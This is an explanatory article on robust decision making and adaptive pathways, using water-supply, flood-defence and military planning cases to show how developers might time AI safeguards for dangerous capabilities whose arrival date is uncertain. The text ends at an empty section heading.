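# Planning for dangerous AI capabilities that cannot be dated: robust decision making and adaptive pathways

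## Why plan for a dangerous AI capability without a date?

Robust decision making (RDM) and adaptive pathways are methods for planning when experts cannot agree on when, or whether, a threat will arrive. RDM tests candidate plans against many simulated futures to find where each one fails. An adaptive pathways plan sets out sequences of measures and the conditions that require a switch from one measure to the next. Analysts developed both methods for defence, water supply and flood protection. Some now propose using them for artificial intelligence, where nobody can say in which year a model will first gain a particular dangerous capability.

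A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm. The usual example is substantial help with making a biological weapon. Developers find out whether a model has such a capability by testing it, and the means of containing it should exist by then. Some of those means take months or years to build. Somebody therefore has to start building them before anyone knows when they will be needed, and may build them too early or for a capability that never appears.

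### Risk and deep uncertainty

A fire insurer does not know which houses will burn next year, but it has decades of claims, and any competitor who studies the same claims will arrive at much the same rates. This is ordinary risk, where the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are agreed on.

Decision theory has a standard rule for such cases. The planner lists the available acts and the possible states of the world, gives each state *j* a probability *p*(*j*), and gives the result of act *i* in state *j* a value *u*(*i*, *j*). The best act is the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum over all states of *p*(*j*) × *u*(*i*, *j*). In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, the philosopher Casey Helgeson (2018) illustrates the set-up with roulette, where the acts are bets, the states are the slots in which the ball can land, and the players agree on the odds.

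Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how probable the outcomes are. In its overview *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, RAND, the American research organisation where much of this work began, adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes.

AI planning has all of these problems. Researchers lack an agreed model of how capabilities appear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. In its example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. They also disagree about probabilities, as the surveys below show. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in a RAND report, *Artificial General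 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still choose differently because they value security and innovation differently.

Decision theorists have rules for choosing when probabilities are missing, such as picking the act whose worst result is least bad. But Helgeson points out that these rules apply only once someone has drawn up the table of acts and states. Most of the work in the applied methods is drawing up this table, which means working out which distinctions between futures matter to the decision and which options nobody has yet considered.

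### Predict, then act

In most planning, analysts estimate how the future will probably go, and planners choose the measures that best suit that forecast. RAND calls this "predict-then-act", and it is a reasonable approach when forecasts are good.

When forecasts are poor, the damage begins early. Helgeson writes that in climate adaptation, planners devise options for the futures that are likely under the forecast, so an overconfident forecast leaves them with too narrow a set of options, however carefully they then choose. Robert Lempert, one of the originators of RDM, argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that there is also a political risk, because advice that rests on predictions can undermine trust when conditions are deeply uncertain.

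The alternative starts from the plan and works backwards to the conditions in which it would fail. Helgeson takes an example from a 2012 study of the reservoirs that supply metropolitan Boston. The plan was to leave the system as it was, and the standard was 95% reliability, meaning a 95% chance of fully meeting demand for water in any given year. The analysts modelled how reliability varied with average rainfall and temperature, then looked for the combinations at which it fell below the standard. On a chart of rainfall against warming, a single diagonal line separates the climates that are wet enough for the existing reservoirs from those that are too dry.

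A climate scientist advising Boston then only has to judge how likely the climate is to cross that line, rather than forecast the city's weather in detail decades ahead. This approach has two drawbacks. "Too dry" covers both a slight shortfall and a disastrous one, and the line applies only to this particular plan, since a larger reservoir would have a different one.

Planners can reverse the question in the same way for AI. They can take a protective measure already in use and ask how capable a model would have to be before that measure failed, which doesn't require predicting when models will be able to help build a weapon.

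### The date that moved thirteen years

One reason not to put a year into the plan is that expert forecasts can shift by more than a decade in little more than a year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports two rounds of a survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, with 738 participants between June and August 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. Both rounds asked about high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines being able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the first round and by 2047 in the second.

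The median date moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, in a little over a year. Between 2016 and 2022 it had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, and a planner could reasonably have thought it was settled. If a government in 2022 had scheduled a protective programme to finish five years before the median date, its deadline would have been 2055. Applying the same rule to the next round gives 2042.

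The larger sample does not seem to explain the change, since researchers from the newly added conferences held similar opinions to those from the original ones. The wording of the question matters a great deal. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which they thought the milestone would reach a set probability, and their 50% point was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for set years, and their 50% point was 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked a separate group about the full automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event, the 50% date was 2116.

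Newer surveys have not settled the date. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveyed AI experts and people with strong forecasting records in April and May. Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) covers only non-physical work and sets a limit on cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of a year before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. The three-year difference from the earlier estimate of 2047 does not show that forecasts have moved later, because the panel, the question and the condition are all different.

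Other forecasters give dates much earlier than 2050. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports an online survey by the AI Futures Project in which the median forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. Members of the project revised their own dates again in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI researcher that outclasses the best human teams to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The member with the earliest forecast had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

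Some of this spread comes from differing definitions, but Sarma and colleagues find that much of it remains even when definitions and information are the same. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. All these dates are also for broad ability, and a model might give substantial help with a weapon years before machines outperform people at everything. Even a perfect forecast of high-level machine intelligence would therefore leave the date of a particular dangerous capability unknown.

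### A river gauge

A town on a river can prepare for a flood without knowing what year it will come. It watches a gauge upstream and evacuates when the water reaches a certain mark.

The water level is a signpost, a quantity or event that planners watch to decide whether a plan must change. The mark is the trigger, the value of the signpost at which a prepared action begins. The lead time runs from when the water reaches the mark to when the response has worked, in this case when the last resident is out. It includes the time people take to notice and decide.

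Suppose the streets flood at 6 metres and the river never rises faster than 25 centimetres an hour. The reading takes an hour to reach the duty officer, the decision takes another hour, and moving everyone takes six. The river can rise 2 metres in those eight hours, so the evacuation mark can be no higher than 4 metres. With a mark at 5 metres, the town could have only four hours, and the buses would still be on the road when the streets flooded. A lower mark is safer but will cause more unnecessary evacuations.

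For AI, the signpost might be a model's score on a test of the skills needed to produce a pathogen. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that keep a capability from causing harm, such as classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests, limits on who may use a model, and protection against someone copying its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that pair thresholds with safeguards.

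A capability threshold marks the point at which a safeguard must be in place. A developer that starts building the safeguard only when a model reaches the threshold has no lead time, and must either hold the model back or go without the safeguard. An earlier trigger would in principle solve this, but to set one the developer has to know how fast the capability can rise. Researchers disagree about how predictable jumps in capability are, and they have no evidence as good as the long records hydrologists have of how fast rivers rise.

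### Where the methods came from

Signposts of this kind have a military origin. In the early 1980s RAND invested heavily in computer simulations of combat to advise on weapons and strategy, but the results depended on assumptions that nobody could verify. Over the following decade, RAND analysts working for the US Army developed assumption-based planning, as Army planners were losing the Soviet opponent they had planned around. Analysts using this method identify which assumptions a plan depends on and which of them could fail, then name signposts that would warn of the failure. In the same period Steven Bankes, also at RAND, argued for exploratory modelling, in which analysts run a model many times under different assumptions to learn what could happen, without predicting what will. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, lists both among the ingredients of RDM, together with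 decision analysis and scenarios.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes applied this approach to civilian questions with horizons of decades. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), which uses sustainable development as its test case, asks which actions chosen today would serve long-term interests across a vast range of plausible futures, rather than what the long-term future will bring. The three look for near-term strategies, which are often adaptive. Their *Shaping the Future* (2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a safety valve, a built-in mechanism that secures cuts in emissions but keeps their cost from running too high.

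Flood planners came to adaptive plans through a more practical problem. A barrier or dike can last a century, and estimates of sea-level rise over a century differ widely. Planners may waste money if they build for the high estimate, or leave a city exposed to flooding if they build for the low one. In Britain, the Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan tied the large decisions about London's defences to observed changes in the estuary, so that planners could make them sooner or later depending on how fast the sea rose. Dutch planners took a similar approach, and in 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands published the best-known version of the method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP). Both traditions are covered in a 2019 handbook, *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, edited by Marchau, Walker and colleagues.

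Proposals to apply this thinking to AI are recent. Sarma and colleagues want governments to ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when AGI will arrive. They argue that defence planners already work this way, preparing for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They would still use forecasts to build scenarios. They also suggest triggers, such as when AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. These triggers are looser than a mark on a river gauge, because reaching one would oblige planners to revise their assumptions about long timelines rather than start a set response such as sending out buses.

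Sarma and colleagues therefore supply signposts but leave open much of what the older methods were designed to work out. Applied to a plan for AI safeguards, robust decision making would search for the combinations of conditions under which the plan fails, such as a fast rise in capability together with a slow decision. Adaptive pathways set the order of responses, including which measure comes next when the present one nears its limit and how far ahead its preparation must begin. In the Boston case, robust decision making identifies the point at which the climate becomes too dry, and adaptive pathways establish how close to that point the climate may come before the water authority has to start construction.

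## How does robust decision making test a plan against many futures?

The Boston result fits on a single chart because it concerns one plan and two uncertain quantities. Most planning problems involve several plans and perhaps a dozen uncertainties, and a plan may fail only when three of those uncertainties turn out badly at once. In these cases, RDM analysts look for the conditions that a plan's failures have in common, use them to improve the plan, and test it again.

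### Setting up the problem

At the start of an RDM study, the people who will make the decision or have to live with it sort what they know and don't know into four categories, abbreviated XLRM. Lempert, Popper and Bankes used this scheme in their 2003 book. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, which affect the outcome but are outside the planner's control. L stands for policy levers, the actions the planner could take. R stands for relationships, usually a computer model that calculates the outcome of a given action under given circumstances. M stands for measures, the quantities the parties will use to judge the result.

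For example, a developer may one day need much stronger protection for its model weights. The uncertainties (X) would be how soon a dangerous capability might arrive, how fast it might rise and how long construction might take. The options (L) would be starting to build now, waiting, and building in stages. The model (R) could be as simple as a spreadsheet that adds the cost of construction to the cost of any period in which the capability exists and the protection does not. The metric (M) would be the total cost.

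People who disagree about the arrival date can all take part, because X holds a range of dates that includes each person's own. Disagreement about M is harder to deal with. Combining construction costs and harm to the public into a single total requires someone to decide how much weight each gets. Analysts can keep the measures separate, as water planners do when they plot reliability against cost, but then there is often no single best plan.

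### Building the futures

In this method, a future is one complete set of values for everything under X. The analysts choose a plausible range for each uncertain quantity and sample combinations across the ranges. They usually do not assign probabilities to the combinations at this stage. The share of runs in which a plan fails depends on which combinations the analysts chose to run, so failing in 60% of runs does not mean that a plan has a 60% chance of failing.

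David Robalino and Lempert published an early study of this kind in 2000, on whether a government that taxes carbon should also subsidise low-carbon technology. Their model, which had thirty uncertain inputs, simulated producers who choose among energy technologies and learn about new ones from each other. They kept only futures in which the model reproduced the economic growth and energy market shares of the previous fifty years. A search algorithm then selected 1,611 of these futures, as varied a set as it could find. Although they all matched the historical record, their emissions for the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

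The simulated policies included rules for changing course. The subsidy ended once the technology's market share passed a set level, or if the share was still below a minimum after a set number of years. The runs therefore tested these stopping rules along with the rest of the policy.

### Regret and other measures of robustness

A robust plan performs well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures. To compare plans, analysts have to measure robustness, which they can do in several ways. The table gives invented costs for the developer's three plans, in arbitrary units, with regret in brackets.

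| Plan | Capability arrives early | Midway | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build safeguards now | 6 (0) | 6 (1) | 6 (6) | 6 |
| Wait | 20 (14) | 12 (7) | 0 (0) | 14 |
| Build in stages on a signpost | 9 (3) | 5 (0) | 2 (2) | 3 |

Regret is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done in that future. If *c*(*i*, *j*) is the cost of plan *i* in future *j*, then

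regret(*i*, *j*) = *c*(*i*, *j*) − min over *k* of *c*(*k*, *j*)

where *k* runs over all the plans on the list. If the capability arrives early, the cheapest plan is to have built at once, for 6. Waiting costs 20, so its regret is 14.

The minimax regret rule selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

choose *i* to minimise: max over *j* of regret(*i*, *j*)

The staged plan has the smallest maximum regret, 3, even though it is the cheapest plan only when the capability arrives midway. It costs the developer 3 more than the cheapest plan if the capability arrives early, and 2 more if it arrives late. Each of the other plans costs far more than the cheapest plan in at least one future.

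Satisficing measures start from a standard that the plan has to meet. With a cost limit *C* and *N* futures, the score of a plan is the share of futures in which it stays within the limit:

share(*i*) = (number of futures *j* in which *c*(*i*, *j*) ≤ *C*) / *N*

If the developer's budget is 6, building now succeeds in all three futures, the staged plan in two and waiting in one. Cutting the budget to 5 moves building now from first place to last, because it then fails in every future, while the staged plan still succeeds in two and waiting in one. The older rule of choosing the plan whose worst result is least bad favours building now, whose worst cost is 6, compared with 9 for the staged plan.

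These nine numbers can therefore support either of two plans, depending on the rule. RDM analysts choose the rule with the people who will use the results, as part of framing the problem. They commonly use some version of the share of futures, because under minimax regret a single extreme future can determine which plan is chosen. But the share depends on which futures the analysts sample. If they had included three late futures instead of one, waiting would meet a limit of 5 in three futures out of five, up from one in three, without any new evidence about the world.

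### Searching for the failures

Once the runs are complete, the analysts look for the conditions under which a plan fails. They can't find the pattern by reading through a thousand runs with ten uncertain inputs, so they use scenario discovery, a statistical search for the few conditions that best describe the failures. Benjamin Bryant and Lempert set out the procedure in 2010, using an algorithm called the patient rule induction method (PRIM).

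The analysts first mark each run as a failure or a success. PRIM starts with a box that contains every run, with each side spanning the range of one input. It tries cutting a thin slice off either end of each range, for example the wettest tenth of the runs or the runs with the lowest prices. It makes the cut that most raises the proportion of failures among the runs still in the box, and repeats. The "patient" in PRIM's full name, Patient Rule Induction Method, refers to the thin slices, which limit the harm that any one poor cut can do.

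Each cut leaves a smaller box, and the analyst chooses one box from the sequence. The algorithm can then widen any unnecessary limit. To find a separate group of failures, it sets aside the runs in the chosen box and starts again on the rest.

Three qualities guide the choice of box:

- Coverage is the number of failures inside the box divided by the number of failures in all the runs.
- Density is the number of failures inside the box divided by the number of runs inside it.
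- Interpretability is how easily people can understand the description. Analysts usually judge it by counting the boxes and the inputs that each box restricts.

A large box tends to have high coverage and low density, because it takes in most of the failures along with many successes. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to a software package for exploratory modelling, uses Bryant and Lempert's settings in an example with 882 runs, of which 89 are cases of interest. PRIM's first box holds 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100%. Its coverage is only 51%, because the other 44 cases lie outside. The box also restricts six inputs, and few officials could keep six conditions in mind at once during a meeting. An analyst might well accept a few successes in the box to get a description with two or three conditions.

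PRIM can also overfit, meaning that some of the limits it sets reflect accidents of the sample. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018), a conference presentation, lists this tendency among PRIM's drawbacks and proposes discarding any box with a restriction that fails a test from Bryant and Lempert. The analyst runs this one-sided binomial test for each input that a box restricts, to estimate how easily chance alone could have produced the gain in density.

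Another problem is that a box can only set a separate limit on each input, so it fits diagonal boundaries poorly. Boston's boundary was diagonal because more rain could make up for more warming. Analysts can rotate the axes before they search, but the resulting conditions combine inputs and are harder to explain.

### Comparing and revising the plans

Once the analysts know which scenario threatens which plan, they return to probabilities and ask how likely that scenario would have to be before a different plan became the better choice.

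To illustrate with the developer's table, we leave out the midway future for simplicity and let *p* be the probability that the capability arrives early. Building now costs 6 whatever happens. Waiting has an expected cost of 20*p*, and the staged plan has an expected cost of 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 7*p*. Waiting is cheapest when *p* is below 2/13 (about 15%), and building now is cheapest when *p* is above 4/7 (about 57%). Between those values, the staged plan is cheapest.

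A manager who thinks the probability of early arrival is 20% and a colleague who thinks it is 50% can therefore agree on the staged plan even though they disagree about the date. Someone who is confident that the probability is near 5% has no reason to agree to it. Philosophers also disagree about whether planners should simply act on their best estimate of *p*.

Robalino and Lempert made a similar comparison, varying two probabilities, one for severe climate damage and one for market conditions that slow the spread of new technology. A carbon tax alone did best when both were low. The tax and subsidy together did best over a larger range of probabilities, and where the tax alone did better, the combination's regret was fairly small.

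The analysts then use the failures to design better plans. In the developer's case, waiting fails if the capability comes early, and building now wastes money if it comes late. Analysts who see both results might think of the staged plan, which spends a little now and makes the rest of the spending depend on a signpost. Adding this plan to the list also changes the other plans' scores. Building now had no regret in the midway future until there was a cheaper plan to compare it with.

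Robalino and Lempert finished by trying to overturn their own conclusion. They had examined only six of the model's thirty inputs closely, so they had a search algorithm vary the others and look for futures in which the conclusion was wrong. The algorithm ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible counter-example. However, a search like this cannot find a cause of failure that nobody has written into the model, no matter how many times it runs.

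### A water plan in Southern California

The best-known application is to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which then served about 800,000 people east of Los Angeles and expected perhaps 300,000 more by 2025. Its 2005 plan was to use 75% more groundwater and recycle more than six times as much wastewater. According to RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008), the agency was confident the plan would work in the climate of the past but had not yet considered how climate change might affect it.

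The RAND team adapted a model of the region's water supply and demand. Climate scientists combined projections from 21 global models, in which summers warmed by 0.1 to 2 °C by 2030 and winter precipitation ranged from about 10% higher to 20% lower. They then resampled local weather records to produce hundreds of possible monthly weather sequences that followed these trends. The RAND team combined these sequences with other uncertainties, including how much imported water would be available, how much rain percolates into the groundwater basin, future costs, and whether the agency would meet its own targets on time.

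The analysts measured a plan by its total cost to 2040, which was the cost of supplying water plus the cost of any shortages. They priced a shortage at about two and a half times the current cost of imported water. A plan failed if its total exceeded $3.75 billion, a limit within 20% of what the agency would pay if all its planning assumptions held. In one adverse future, supply cost $3.4 billion and shortages another $1.9 billion.

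The existing plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures tested, all of which had declining precipitation. The test left out wetter futures, so this count shows how the plan copes with drying but does not estimate its overall chance of failure.

Scenario discovery showed that high costs were likely only when three conditions occurred together: precipitation fell sharply, climate change cut deeply into imported supplies, and less rain percolated into the groundwater basin. Lempert (2008), in *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*, reports that these three factors explain 70% of the plan's failures.

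The team had earlier drawn up four scenarios by hand, varying whether the climate became hotter and drier and whether the agency met its targets, the two factors that seemed most important. In the hotter, drier climate, shortages occurred in 19% of years if the agency met its targets and in 42% if it missed them. This comparison was useful for persuading people to meet the targets. But the scenarios did not vary imports or percolation separately, and the statistical search showed that both mattered.

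The team then compared nine plans. One was the existing plan, unchanged. Four added measures at the start and made no later changes. *Robust Decision Making*, a briefing from the climate adaptation research project MEDIATION, explains that the other four were adaptive, with a signpost that the agency would check every five years. The signpost was the margin between available supply and demand, averaged over five years. If it fell below a trigger value, the agency would invest in more efficient water use and capture more storm water.

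Updating the existing plan in this way reduced the failures from about 120 to 30, with no additional measures at the start. Lempert and David Groves published the full analysis in 2010. In MEDIATION's summary, their promising robust strategy was to start by expanding a groundwater storage programme and speeding up recycling, then monitor the margin and add measures if it shrank. This removed more than 80% of the high-cost outcomes.

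Carrying out all the improvements immediately, with no later adjustment, eliminated almost all the failures, more than adaptation did. RAND notes that such a programme could also take up a lot of staff time and political goodwill, which the model did not count. The agency decided to invest more in efficiency in the near term, then monitor and adapt.

The agency also expected many local measures to cost less than importing water, so acting early would save money even if the climate stayed the same. Many planners lack this advantage. For example, a developer that builds safeguards for a capability that never appears may have no savings to offset the cost.

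Lempert and his colleagues surveyed agency staff, local elected officials, community representatives and others at four workshops. Participants strongly agreed that the RDM scenarios gave results they could use in planning, but only somewhat agreed that traditional scenarios did. They strongly disagreed that the RDM scenarios were easy to explain to decision-makers. After the final workshop, 40% thought bad climate outcomes for the agency were more likely than they had previously thought, and 75% had more confidence in the planners' ability to manage the effects. The surveys measured what people believed straight after a presentation, not whether the agency went on to make better decisions.

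### Which munitions to buy

Defence planners have to buy weapons years before they know which wars they will fight. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016), Lempert, Warren and colleagues tested RDM for the US Department of Defense on the question of how many of each type of air-launched munition to stock.

Lempert and colleagues simulated many thousands of possible twenty-year series of campaigns, whereas a plan built around one expected war would match the stock of weapons to that war's targets. In each series, a fast model allocated the available weapons to the targets. A detailed combat simulation that takes a day to run would be too slow to test each plan against thousands of futures.

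Lempert and colleagues modelled a series of campaigns rather than a single war, which let them study how the stock is replenished. Each campaign uses up part of the stock, and what the planners buy afterwards determines what they have for the next. The study found that the robust strategy depended on the rules for replenishment as well as on the initial mix. A purchasing plan that specifies only quantities therefore omits part of the robust strategy.

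Lempert and colleagues found one strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures. They presented the work as a proof of concept, so it shows that the analysis is feasible at this scale, but not how the strategy would perform in real procurement. Three years later, *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed planning methods for the US Air Force and singled out RDM as suitable for choosing future capabilities. Both studies came from RAND, so the recommendation is not independent support for the method.

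## How do adaptive pathways decide when to change course?

In the Inland Empire study, the adaptive plans added measures whenever the margin between water supply and demand fell below a trigger value. Someone had to pick that margin as the signpost to watch, set the trigger value, and decide which measures would follow. Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) note in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* that RDM gives clear guidance on finding a plan's weaknesses but is less clear about how to specify signposts and triggers. Adaptive pathways offer more guidance on this, using ideas that go back to the assumption-based planning RAND developed for the US Army.

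### What a plan takes for granted

In assumption-based planning, an assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) tells analysts to list these assumptions and keep those that are both important and vulnerable. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly if it were false. It is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers.

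When the RAND team tried this on a draft of the Army's future doctrine, they found 23 assumptions, eight of which the documents never stated. One unstated assumption was that American long-range weapons would remain effective, and the doctrine made little sense without it. The assumption that the Army would fight alongside allies was not important in this sense, because the Army would operate in much the same way without them.

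To find out what might make the assumptions fail, the team asked sixteen analysts and officers to imagine waking after thirty years of sleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before they had to work out what the Army should now be doing. Their questions, such as whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman, showed which changes they thought could matter.

The analysts then attach signposts to each vulnerable assumption and look for shaping actions, which are meant to control whether the assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it does. Dewar and colleagues give the example of a picnic. The hosts cannot shape the weather, but they can hedge by clearing a room indoors and putting the barbecue under the eaves. For the long-range weapons, the main shaping action was research to keep them ahead of enemy countermeasures.

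A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. Some technological signposts are fairly good, because an enemy usually demonstrates a new weapon well before fielding it. Political change is harder to interpret. If planners fear that the United Nations will take over America's policing role, a single UN intervention is weak evidence, and even interventions in three of the next four conflicts would not be conclusive.

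Dewar and colleagues decide whether an action can wait for a signpost by asking whether there will be warning that the assumption is failing. If warning will come early enough to complete the action, the organisation can wait. If there will be no warning, it can still wait provided the action would work quickly enough after the assumption fails. Otherwise, it should consider acting now. An AI developer that needs two years to build stronger protection for its model weights, and expects six months' warning from its tests, would have to consider starting at once.

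### Preparing the responses in advance

Assumption-based planning is mainly a way to improve an existing plan. Dynamic adaptive planning, which Walker and others first outlined in 2001, makes signposts and prepared responses part of the plan from the beginning. *Dynamic Adaptive Planning (DAP)*, by Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel, illustrates the method with a simplified plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport.

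The planners first define success and draft an initial plan. Schiphol's operator wanted room for its main airline to grow, which assumes that aviation will grow. Walker and colleagues changed the goal to keeping the airport's market share, which the airport could do even if air traffic shrank. Under their initial plan, the airport would use its existing runways more efficiently and quietly, insulate nearby buildings against noise, and draw up plans for a new runway and terminal without building either.

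Next the planners add actions to take immediately, which come in five types:

- Mitigating actions reduce harms that are nearly certain, such as opposition from residents, whom the airport could compensate for noise.
- Hedging actions reduce or spread the risk from harms that may never come.
- Seizing actions take advantage of opportunities that are nearly certain.
- Exploiting actions do the same for uncertain opportunities.
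- Shaping actions try to change outside conditions, for example by funding research into better transport links to the airport.

Planners also prepare responses in advance, to carry out when a signpost reaches its trigger. A defensive action protects the plan without changing it, a corrective action adjusts it, and a capitalising action takes advantage of an unexpected opportunity. If the trigger shows that the plan's goals or basic assumptions no longer hold, planners reassess the whole plan. Preparation can include engineering designs, funding arrangements and political agreements, so that little remains except to carry out the response.

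Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, point out that this approach gives planners no clear guidance on the order of actions, or on whether to hedge against a weakness now or watch it and respond later. They therefore combined it with a technique for sequencing measures to create DAPP.

### A condition in place of a date

The sequencing depends on knowing when each measure will stop working. Like the Boston study, *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change* (Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2010) starts with existing policies, in this case for Dutch water management, and assesses how much climate change would make them fail. Dutch officials had a practical reason to want this, because new national climate scenarios in 2006 had forced them to update plans based on the old ones.

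The tipping point of a measure is the condition under which it no longer meets its objective. Suppose a dike keeps a town safe until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. If *L* is the limit, *h* the rise so far and *r* the yearly rate, the dike will last for

years remaining = (*L* − *h*) / *r*

If a dike fails its objective once the sea has risen 50 centimetres, that rise is its tipping point. Starting from no rise, the sea would reach it in 100 years at 5 millimetres a year, or in 50 years at 10 millimetres. New research on ice sheets could move the date by half a century, but the tipping point would still be 50 centimetres, so the planners would have to recalculate the date but could keep the plan. For an AI safeguard, the tipping point would be a level of capability.

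Haasnoot and colleagues call the resulting date the measure's sell-by date, and it only has to be roughly right. Planners might conclude that a measure will last about 50 years, and between 40 and 60. If their model is fast enough, they simulate many possible sequences of future years and base the estimate on the spread of dates at which the measure fails.

As with the river town's evacuation mark, the trigger has to come before the tipping point. If raising the dike takes 20 years and the sea could rise by 10 millimetres a year, the town must start work when the rise reaches 30 centimetres. The trigger, unlike the tipping point, depends on how fast the sea rises, so planners still need to do some forecasting.

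### The IJsselmeer on a metro map

Haasnoot and colleagues divide DAPP into ten steps and work through them for the IJsselmeer, a large lake in the Rhine delta that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They took the problem from the Dutch Delta Programme and simplified it heavily.

They first defined success over the next hundred years as no floods, no damage to nature, and enough fresh water, with a shortage about once in ten years at most. They then compared this goal with scenarios including Crowd, in which the climate warms moderately, and Warm, in which it warms by 2 °C by 2100 and summers have 19% less rain. Existing policy would probably be adequate for about 30 years.

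The team then listed possible measures and estimated how long each would last. Earlier modelling showed how many centimetres of lake water the country would need in average, dry and extremely dry years in 2050 and 2100. The team assumed steady change over time and used expert judgement where there were no model results. The table lists seven of the ten measures they considered for water supply.

| Measure | Lasts until | Relative cost |
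|---|---|---|
| Improve current policy with flexible lake levels | 2030–2040 | None or minor |
| Raise the lake to +0.1 m with existing structures | 2050–2060 | None or minor |
| Manage regional water more efficiently | 2050–2070 | Low |
| Raise the lake to +0.6 m in spring and adapt structures | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Raise the lake to +1.1 m in spring and adapt structures | After 2100 | Moderate |
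| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Moderate |
| Turn farmland over to nature or towns | After 2100 | Low |

The team drew these results as a pathways map, which looks like a metro map. Each measure is a line that runs from left to right through time and ends in a terminal at its tipping point. Circles mark the points where planners can transfer to another measure. The map has two time axes, one for each scenario, so the same terminal can have different dates under Crowd and Warm. All the routes meet the objectives, but they differ in cost and side effects.

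A reader starts on the left, on the line for current policy, and must transfer before that line ends. One route goes to more efficient regional water use, then to the small rise in the lake's level and, if necessary, to a larger rise or different crops. Haasnoot and colleagues faded out routes that begin with a large measure, since the country may never need it and could still adopt it later.

They then marked the routes that people with different values would prefer. Someone who wants the government to control water would manage the lake's level, someone who puts the environment first would change crops or move farming elsewhere, and someone who believes in markets would rely on new technology. All three could accept more efficient water use as a first step, so they can begin without agreeing on the later steps.

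The resulting plan starts with flexible lake levels and more efficient regional water use. The larger rise in the lake would not be needed before 2080, but the government can keep it possible by restricting construction outside the dikes. It can also pay for research on hardier crops. When a sluice is due for maintenance, engineers can rebuild it to work at higher or lower lake levels.

The last steps are to carry out these first actions and monitor the signposts. The area of farmland and the choice of crops are useful signposts for water demand because they change slowly and are easy to observe. Peak river flows are a less useful signpost for climate change because they vary so much naturally that a trend is very hard to detect.

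The dates in the table are rough. Newer model results showed that the pathways met a much stricter standard than intended, one shortage in a hundred years instead of one in ten. Under the intended standard, existing policy might last about 50 years rather than 30. A tipping point therefore shifts when the objective changes. Haasnoot and colleagues observe that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague on purpose.

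### Lock-in and the price of an open option

An earlier decision may make later options impossible or far too expensive, which planners call lock-in. Changing from one measure to another can therefore be harder than it looks on a pathways map.

At the IJsselmeer, a lake in the Netherlands, a decision about floods could remove options for dealing with drought. As the sea rises, the Dutch need a way to get excess water out of the lake. They could let the lake rise with the sea, so that water still drains out by gravity, and raise the surrounding dikes to match. Or they could keep the lake at its present level and install large pumps, but that would rule out the three water-supply measures that depend on a higher lake.

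Even when a transfer is possible, it may be costly, because someone has to alter, move or demolish what the earlier measure left behind. With transfer costs included, a series of small, cheap measures can cost more than one large measure. Planners can reduce some of these costs by paying for preparations early, but they may never need those preparations.

Suppose a town can reserve a strip of land behind its dike for €2 million. Widening the dike later would then cost €10 million, instead of the €30 million it would cost if the town had to buy and demolish houses. The reserve therefore saves €20 million if the town ever has to widen the dike. Leaving interest aside, it is worth buying if the chance of needing the wider dike is above 2/20, or 10%.

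Timing also matters. If the need would arise in 40 years and the town discounts future costs at 3% a year, the €20 million saving is worth 20 / 1.03⁴⁰, or about €6.1 million, today. The chance would then have to be above 33%. Planners who prefer not to assign probabilities still have to judge whether the chance is above or below such a threshold. Keeping every option open doesn't avoid that judgment, because each option has a cost, and some of it may fall on people who are not allowed to build on their own land.

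### Combining pathways with robust decision making

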